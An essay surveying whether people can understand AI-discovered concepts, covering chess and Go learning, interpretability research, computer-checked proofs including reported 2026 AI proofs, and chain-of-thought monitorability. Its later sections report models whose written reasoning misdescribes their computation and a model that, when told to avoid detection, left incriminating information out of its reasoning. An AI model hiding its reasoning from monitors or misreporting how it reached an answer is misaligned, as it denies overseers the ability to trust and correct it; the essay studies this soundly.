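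*Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, reports that the quality of play was fairly stable until 2017, then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment with something like the comparison group missing from the chess study. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

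This is good evidence that people learned something from the programs, but not that they understood it. Players can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, which either copying or understanding could explain. Novel moves are better evidence of understanding, but a player may have found them by consulting a program at home.

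Players also remain far behind Go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares them using Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. No human has exceeded 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the usual formula holds across such a large gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Some of this gap must come from the program's speed, and the ratings don't measure how much comes from concepts that players haven't learned.

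In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task with proper controls. Their 1,155 participants chose paths through networks of points, where each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. A program that practised on 1,000 networks found this strategy in under five minutes.

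The researchers arranged the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations. Participants in later generations could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the programs, and in 9 of them people were still passing it on in the last generation, long after the programs had gone. In the later generations of the mixed populations, 30 to 50 per cent of people also described the strategy in writing, so they weren't all just copying moves.

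People therefore almost never found this idea on their own, but many could understand it once they saw it. An AGI might make many discoveries of this kind. But this one can be stated in one sentence, and people missed it because of a bias, not because it was complicated.

### Explanations that make people worse

The grandmasters and the people in Brinkmann's experiment learned from demonstrations. In another experiment, a machine stated its rules in words, which helped people when the rule was short but made them do worse when it was longer.

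In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a program that learns explicit rules, rather than a neural network. It learned to win at noughts and crosses with rules that relied on the idea of a *pair*, two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves was to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one.

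The rule for winning in three moves was longer. You make a move that gives you exactly one pair, and after your opponent blocks it, you must be able to use the two-move rule.

Most adults already know how to play noughts and crosses, so the researchers disguised it as a game about capturing territory on islands. They compared two groups of 29 people. Both groups saw examples of good and bad moves, and one also received explanations based on the program's rules. The explanations had no clear effect on how well people played positions they could win in one move. They helped with two-move wins, but people who received them did worse on three-move wins.

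Ai and colleagues propose that a machine's explanation helps only if it is short enough for people to learn and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. When participants described their strategies, those recruited online could state only about two of the three-move rule's seven parts, and university students about four. People who learned part of the rule may have been worse off than those who had worked out their own approach.

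The experiment was small, and both groups included only people with close to average scores beforehand. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The exact limit of two or four parts is therefore uncertain, but the general result fits what psychologists have found about working memory.

Many children learn the three-move rule as "make a threat that forces a block, then make two threats at once", so the result also doesn't mean that the rule is too hard for people to learn. Once children think of two simultaneous threats as a single thing, they have much less to remember. For a similar reason, Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a complicated rule in stages.

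### A network that adds by trigonometry

Ai and colleagues' program wrote what it had learned as rules, so they could translate it directly into English. A neural network contains only numbers, so researchers have to work out its rules. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that had learned to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. During training, the network first memorised the answers it had seen, and only much later began to get new sums right.

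This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network's method, applied to the ordinary clock, goes like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. The 9 becomes 270° and the 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine them with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching formula for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 420°.
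3. Give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between 420° and that answer's angle. For 2 o'clock the difference is 360°, so the score is 1, the highest possible. For 3 o'clock it is 0.87.
4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2° apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network avoids this by using clock hands that turn faster. If a hand turns 35 times as fast, neighbouring numbers are about 112° apart, and a neighbour's score falls to −0.37. Some wrong answers still score well with any one hand, so the network adds the scores from five hands that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer gets a perfect score from all of them.

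Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing signals from the network. It could no longer add when they removed the signals for these five speeds, but it still could when they kept those and removed the others.

This method of adding is unfamiliar, but it relies on familiar concepts, so anyone who knows some trigonometry can see why it works and how a network might use it to add modulo 59. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design sometimes learned another method, which uses the midpoint between two points on the circle. An explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another.

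### How much of a large model researchers can explain

The addition network had a single main layer and did one simple task. Large language models do a vast number of tasks, and researchers have explained only small parts of these models.

Researchers usually break a network's activity down into *features*, patterns that each seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a city or a programming error. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a tool that used 16 million features to describe the activity at one point in GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. When they replaced that activity with the tool's reconstruction, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features had missed much of what made GPT-4 good, and people hadn't checked what most of them meant.

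In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affected one another in a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the size of the answer while others computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the 1. So people can't rely on a model's own account of how it works, even if that account is easy to understand and describes a correct method.

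Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they had explained only part of the computation, and it could take hours to understand what the model did with a few dozen words.

In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described in more detail how the same model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on one curve and the line width as a position on another. It rotates one curve relative to the other to compute how much room is left. This mechanism resembles the clock in the addition network, and it is just as easy to understand once somebody has found it.

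AI companies have since released much more capable models, and an explanation of one habit of Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't necessarily apply to them. Researchers also chose these behaviours partly because they looked tractable, so the rest of a model may be harder to understand. Whatever remains unexplained isn't necessarily alien, since the tools may be breaking it down in the wrong way.

### Whether every machine concept has a human explanation

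Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is about this unexplained remainder. It is the conjecture that people can understand everything important about how a model behaves or, in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to find the actual steps by which a network reaches its answers, as Nanda's team did, depends on this principle. If people can't understand the methods that networks learn, this research programme can't succeed, however good its tools become.

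Researchers already know every number in a network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe and still not understand the weather. Researchers have to guess that features exist and then test the guess, as physicists did with particles they proposed before anyone could detect them. More data about the network therefore won't be enough, because somebody has to think of the right concepts.

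Their account of how networks learn gives one reason to hope that people can understand what a network has learned. A network can answer new questions only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and the data has regularities because the world does. Those regularities make it possible to describe briefly what the network has learned. A network that had only memorised random answers might not have a short description, but it would also be useless on new questions.

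This shows at most that a short description exists, and it might be short only when written using the network's own concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. People could understand each rule, but there might be too many for anyone to predict their combined effect.

The experiments support the weak form more than the strong one. Nanda's team understood nearly everything important about one tiny network, and the grandmasters seem to have learned something about most of the concepts they were taught. But researchers had selected those concepts for being teachable. A better test of the strong form would be to teach several groups of strong players concepts that had failed this selection, over months rather than an hour, while other groups studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the players learned nearly all of the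 concepts, that would be strong evidence for optimism. If there were some that no group could learn, we would at least have specific candidates for alien concepts, though a later teacher might still find a way to explain them.

### New words for machine concepts

Part of the difficulty may be that people have no words for what a model has learned. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with puzzles, and they remark that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who was also an author of the AlphaZero study, argue that people should invent new words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines.

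A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to convey something. "Good move" is too vague to teach anyone chess, while a list of 16,384 weights is too detailed to remember. Chess players already have words that meet both requirements, such as "fork" for a move that attacks two pieces at once. A beginner who learns the word can think of a fork as a single idea, notice forks in new positions and discuss them with other players.

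Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary to show that the idea could work. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted only the numbers for each new word, until including that word in a request had the effect they wanted. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

People already understood both of these concepts, so the experiment was about teaching human concepts to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is more relevant to whether people could comprehend an AGI. A new word would let people refer to a machine's concept and ask the machine for more examples of it, but they could do both without understanding the concept.

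In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what the new words meant. They checked each explanation by substituting it for the word in a request and seeing whether it had the same effect. Many explanations made sense to people. Others included what the researchers called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had a similar effect on the model but seemed to people to have nothing to do with the concept. An explanation can therefore pass this check without helping anyone understand the word, so researchers would also have to test it on people.

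## Computer proofs that no person has followed

Since 1976, mathematicians have accepted some theorems because a computer worked through more cases than anybody could read. People can check these results but can't follow them from beginning to end. AI systems added many more in 2026.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kempe's faulty proof of 1879 contained much of the right strategy. He imagined the smallest map that needed five colours and tried to show that it couldn't exist. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has three, we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has.

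A country with four neighbours is harder, because the neighbours may be red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue all along it, which leaves red free for the country in the middle. If it does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can do the same with green and yellow. For five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once, which can interfere with each other.

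Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken repaired this step in 1976. They used a list of more than 1,400 larger arrangements of countries in place of a country with five neighbours. They proved that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer took over a thousand hours to confirm that such a map couldn't contain any. Anyone who has followed Kempe's argument about four neighbours can understand the strategy, but nobody has worked through all the arrangements by hand.

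The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. He concluded that people believe the four-colour theorem partly because of evidence that computers are reliable, much as they believe a physical theory because of experiments. He imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon, who proves many theorems that his colleagues can follow and then announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check. They trust him so much that they start to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was logically no different, although we have better reasons to trust computers.

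Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. In his view, computers simply gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also include calculations, and that anyone who accepts a long calculation is trusting whoever did it. Proofs by people can also be too long to survey. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and it runs to more than ten thousand pages.

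These replies are convincing about whether we know the theorem is true, but they don't help anyone who wants to know why. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston thought that few of Appel and Haken's critics doubted the theorem, but that the critics still wanted a proof people could understand.

Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, but they still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, so a sceptic now only has to trust a small checking program instead of Appel and Haken's code and hundreds of pages of work done by hand. Gonthier's proof largely removes Tymoczko's worry about reliability, but it doesn't provide the understanding Thurston was talking about.

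### Two hundred terabytes about red and blue numbers

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether we could colour every whole number red or blue without making all three members of any triple the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that we can do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825.

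There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so their program couldn't try them all. Instead it made a few choices and worked out what followed. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue too, then 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processors took two days to reach a contradiction in every one. The record of these deductions filled 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

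Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in information at 10 bits per second. At that rate, someone who read for 16 hours a day over an 80-year life would get through about 2 gigabytes, so reading this proof would take roughly 95,000 lives. The researchers who produced the proof also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, which would take 32 lives to read.

It isn't clear that these readers would understand any more than they did after the first few pages. A much smaller problem shows what is missing. Suppose we colour the whole numbers red or blue and want to avoid any sum, such as 1 + 3 = 4 or 1 + 1 = 2, whose numbers are all the same colour. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4, and 5 must be blue because 1 + 4 = 5. But now 2 + 3 = 5 is entirely blue, so we can't colour the numbers from 1 to 5 without such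 a sum.

This is the same kind of proof as the one about triples, and it explains little. But in 1916 Issai Schur used an argument that a student can learn in an afternoon to prove that *any* finite number of colours eventually fails for sums. Anyone who understands his argument can apply it to three colours or thirty, whereas someone who had read all 200 terabytes of the proof about triples would still need a new and much larger search to find out what happens with three colours.

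So the record seems to contain little to understand beyond its method, which takes a few minutes to learn. There may be a general argument about triples like Schur's, and an AGI might find it, but reading the record faster probably wouldn't help it do so. Even that argument might not explain why the limit is exactly 7,825, which may have no better explanation than the search itself.

### How formal proof became fast

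Gonthier finished his formal proof 29 years after Appel and Haken announced their proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. His proof relied heavily on computer calculations, and after more than four years the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014.

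Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.

Some mathematicians have also come to understand a proof better by checking it with a computer. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems because he wasn't sure of the proof. Volunteers formalised the hardest part within about six months in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the objects in the argument in his head at once, and that the project taught him what made his proof work. The computer kept track of the details while people looked for the main idea.

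Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small part of its code, can confirm each step from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

### OpenAI's claim about Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed, which they call a blow-up. In 2022 two mathematicians proved that a version of the simpler Euler equations, which ignore friction, can blow up. Their 177-page proof relied so heavily on computers that it revived the argument about what a proof is, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022).

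On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations themselves. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes it as a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. The blow-up requires an outside force to push the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Willison, its AI agents took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages to find the proof. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

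People have been much slower. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist, told Science News that he didn't think anybody had fully verified the 166-page paper "on the human side". Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. In mid-October, several research groups were still working through it and leading experts found it difficult to read, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026). People still hadn't verified it to their satisfaction in early December, judging by UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report.

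Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If they are right, the theorem may be secure even though the people studying the 166-page written proof are trying to understand a different argument from the one Lean checked, and that argument could contain mistakes.

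Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, were working on the same equations. They started from an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and used language models to explore the possibilities, according to Scientific American. In November they posted a 79-page paper in which they claimed a blow-up with no outside force. Nobody could fully check it at the time because they hadn't released a file of numerical data that one step needs, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

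On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. Counts of the separate results range from over 350 (Bumiller, *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*) to 706 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). According to Torres, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote over a month later that nobody had yet run the standard tests on many of them. Even at a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to understand them all.

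People can follow a single result of moderate size. Anthropic staff had asked the company's model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and earlier in 2026 it found a smaller result instead. Anthropic says Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the result until they could see how it related to earlier work.

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, errors like this never grow much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. Most mathematicians came to believe it without a proof.

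On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Buzzard had recently listed four questions to ask about any such release, and Torres describes how other people answered them:

1. **Does the formal statement match the real problem?** The theorem matched the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
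2. **Does the code compile?** Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled it independently.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two comparison programs confirmed that the code hadn't changed the definitions to make the theorem easy.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted the proof as well.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

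On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted an unfinished 940-page draft of a proof by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Mathematicians could read this proof but couldn't rely on it, the opposite of their situation with Alpöge's. Another expert had been reading the draft for months, yet readers using AI models reported errors within about eight hours of the posting.

Alpöge knows where the argument came from. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for the full one. The proof is based on Stepanov's method for a related, already solved problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That method depends on counting repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating them with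 a chain of transformations whose length is the square root of the number we count up to, so a count up to a million needs a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians, but he also seemed to think the length was the natural choice.

This step surprised him and then seemed inevitable, which suggests that he comprehends at least this much of the proof. But he doesn't comprehend all of it. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

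Much of the code seems to be clutter. Alpöge said it was full of garbage and he expected massive simplification. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that within weeks people had cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that Fields medallists were starting to understand it. No other report confirms those figures, and the people who reached 76,000 lines were aiming for the shortest code, which may not be easier to understand. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, or perhaps under 1,000.

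We can compare these proofs by how long a person would take to read each one once, at 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day. For the last three rows, we assume 40 characters per line of code and 3,000 per page.

| Proof | Size | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | 200 terabytes | 95,000 lives |
| Pythagorean triples, compressed | 68 gigabytes | 32 lives |
| Riemann hypothesis, first release | 17 million lines | 26 years |
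| Riemann hypothesis, shortest reported | 76,000 lines | 6 weeks |
| Navier-Stokes, OpenAI's paper | 166 pages | 1 week |

Experts were still struggling with OpenAI's paper after more than a month, so length clearly isn't the only obstacle. A reader also has to work out what each part of an argument is for, which was evidently hard in this case.

### What mathematicians want besides a proof

Thurston wrote that mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Many people who reacted to the Riemann proof expressed a similar view. Maynard said that mathematicians wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof didn't answer the question "why?" at all, according to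 The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The New Indian Express quotes Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, comparing the AI's work to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

Understanding a proof is of practical use because its ideas may solve other problems. Saha hopes that people who understand this proof will build new areas of mathematics and form new conjectures. Some benefits don't require understanding, though. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if the proof is correct, they no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

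Mathematicians disagree more about when understanding has to come. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who had found the right book in a library containing every possible book. Calegari thought the work on the hypothesis could now begin. A few mathematicians go further. Doron Zeilberger, who has long listed his computer as a co-author, has argued for decades that his colleagues attach too much importance to proofs that people can follow.

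The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million each for the Navier-Stokes and Riemann problems, sides with those who want understanding. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called Alpöge's announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but didn't say whether the institute accepted the proof. It said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and that the institute's rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

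Philosophers disagree about what this understanding consists of. Boston Review describes one account in which people understand a proof when they can reconstruct the plan behind it, and another in which they must be able to reason successfully with it. Alpöge might meet the first standard for the broad outline of his proof, but by early December nobody had publicly shown that they met the second for the whole proof.

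### Long proofs and strange ones

A proof can be hard to follow because it is long, even though each part uses ideas mathematicians already have, or because it is so strange that a reader who checks every line still can't see how the argument works. Only the second kind of difficulty would suggest that an AGI has concepts people lack.

The clearest example of a strange computer proof is short, unlike the four-colour and Pythagorean proofs, which are long but not strange. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians failed to settle the question for over sixty years. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled it after about eight days of searching. The proof was brief enough to check by hand, but it consisted of long strings of nested symbols with no visible plan. Its strangeness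 came largely from the presentation. Ingo Dahn reorganised the proof in 1998 so that people could follow its structure, and Louis Kauffman later reworked it in a notation of boxes to understand it himself.

The Riemann proof is hard to follow mainly because it is long. Torres reports that Tao's first impression was that it drew on much of the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other fields, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People created these subjects, though few know all of them. The proof may also be strange in places, since WIRED Japan says that much of it goes against human intuition. But Claude's chain of transformations stopped seeming strange to Alpöge once he had thought about it.

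A formal proof also limits how strange its concepts can be. Lean accepts a new concept only if the code defines it in terms of earlier ones, so a patient reader can trace any concept back to ideas that mathematicians already use. The reader may still not understand why the concept is useful, just as nobody could learn chess by reading AlphaZero's weights.

People also chose nearly all of the famous problems in this record, and chose them because they could understand the questions. An AGI that picked its own questions might prove theorems whose statements no one could understand. Even among problems people chose, a short proof that experts studied for years without learning to use its ideas elsewhere would be much better evidence of an alien concept than 17 million lines that they have had for a few weeks.

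## Whether future designs would remove the limits or move them

Nobody wrote Alpöge's 17 million lines of code with readers in mind, so mathematicians have had to make sense of them afterwards. Designers could try to avoid this by building AI systems that are easier to follow, using AI to help people judge or learn what other systems have found, or extending the human brain. Each approach would make something easier but tends to leave people relying on something else they can't fully inspect.

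### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, could help people understand how a model reached a result. Most of these models are *transformers*, which pass numbers through a stack of layers to produce one word, or part of a word, at a time. A transformer can send a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a word and then reading it, so a long enough piece of step-by-step reasoning has to go through text.

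*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model can do between readable words. Its measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the longest sequence of steps that have to happen one after another without a readable step among them. For example, adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but only 10 rounds if many pairs are added at once, because each round halves how many numbers are left. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the opaque serial depth is at most 4,490 simple operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest.

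Other designs allow much more unread work. Suppose a model has 50 layers and reasons for 1,000 words. If we count each layer, and each direct transfer of numbers from one word to the next, as a single step, the longest unread sequences are roughly as follows:

| Design | Unread steps in a row |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 50 |
| Looped transformer that uses 20 of its layers three times | 90 |
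| Recurrent network, which also passes numbers directly from word to word | 1,050 |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds numbers back in instead of writing words | 50,000 |
| Any model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

The figure for latent reasoning assumes that nobody can read the numbers, which may be too pessimistic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports detecting misaligned reasoning from the internal states of one such model, even when its output looked fine. But a detector for one known problem doesn't let anyone follow an argument. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) studied two small language models during training and found that once their reasoning was entirely internal, their answers stopped responding properly to changes in the reasoning steps. Even if someone decoded such steps, they might have little to do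 with the answer.

Readable text doesn't necessarily explain a computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable step is only a snapshot of part of one. A chain of thought often explains more than that because language models learn from human writing, in which people give their reasons. But training can also reward a model for solving hard problems, which is a different goal from imitating human writing, and a lot more of this training could make its text less like ours. An AGI's written reasoning might therefore be easier to follow where it resembled human reasoning than where its ideas were new.

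In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish *legibility*, whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning, from *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on both in October 2025, but another language model assigned the scores, so they are only indirect evidence about human readers.

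A chain of thought can score well on both measures and still misdescribe what the model did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it added 36 and 59. Researchers can test for this by changing the written reasoning. If a model adding those numbers writes that 6 plus 9 is 15, they can change the 15 to 16 and let it continue. If it still answers 95 without correcting the mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments like this, including some in which researchers cut the reasoning short or paraphrased it, and reports that how closely the text reflects the computation depends on the task as well as the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that models can leave out the true causes of their decisions, and that it is still hard to predict when they will.

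The reasoning of more capable models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

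It is unclear whether Astra's design made its reasoning harder to read. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which saves computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Measured by unread steps, a modest amount of looping is no worse than a taller stack of layers, since 90 layers used once perform as many as the looped model in the table. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in readability to greater intelligence instead. If he is right, keeping the ordinary design wouldn't by itself keep the reasoning readable.

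Monitoring is also easier than comprehension. A person can notice that a model is planning to cheat on a test without understanding any of the mathematics in the test.

### Training models to write answers people can check

Developers could instead train a model to write for less knowledgeable readers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using primary-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually most of the text was unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

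The researchers then used a game between two models, a large *prover* and a much smaller *verifier*:

1. They trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, they rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, they rewarded it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
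3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started another round.

The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to make its solutions easy to tell apart from convincing wrong ones. After training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and many more of the new solutions were correct. But the prover got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

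Solutions written for a small model also became clearer to people, which was encouraging because developers can't ask people to judge millions of solutions. The game worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a verifier with too little ability may be unable to do the job at all, although poor settings might also explain the failure. If people were that far behind an AGI, it might be unable to write solutions they could reliably check.

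The people in this experiment also already understood primary-school maths and were short only of time, so the results don't show whether a model could make a new idea legible. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check an answer, from an explanation of how the model found it. A legible proof might also show a reader why the theorem is true, but the experiment didn't measure this.

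The legibility tax may be avoidable. The high scores that Emmons and colleagues found a year later suggest that models can become much more capable and still write legibly, at least as judged by another model. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest letting one model reason without having to be legible and training a second to turn the result into a clear argument. This would work well for a mathematical proof, because readers could check the new version without knowing how the first model found it. For advice about a patient or an economy, readers might also need to know whether the clear argument reflected the original reasoning.

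### Debating in front of a human judge

Some answers are too long for a person to check, even if every part is clear. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a person. The person doesn't have to read everything, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

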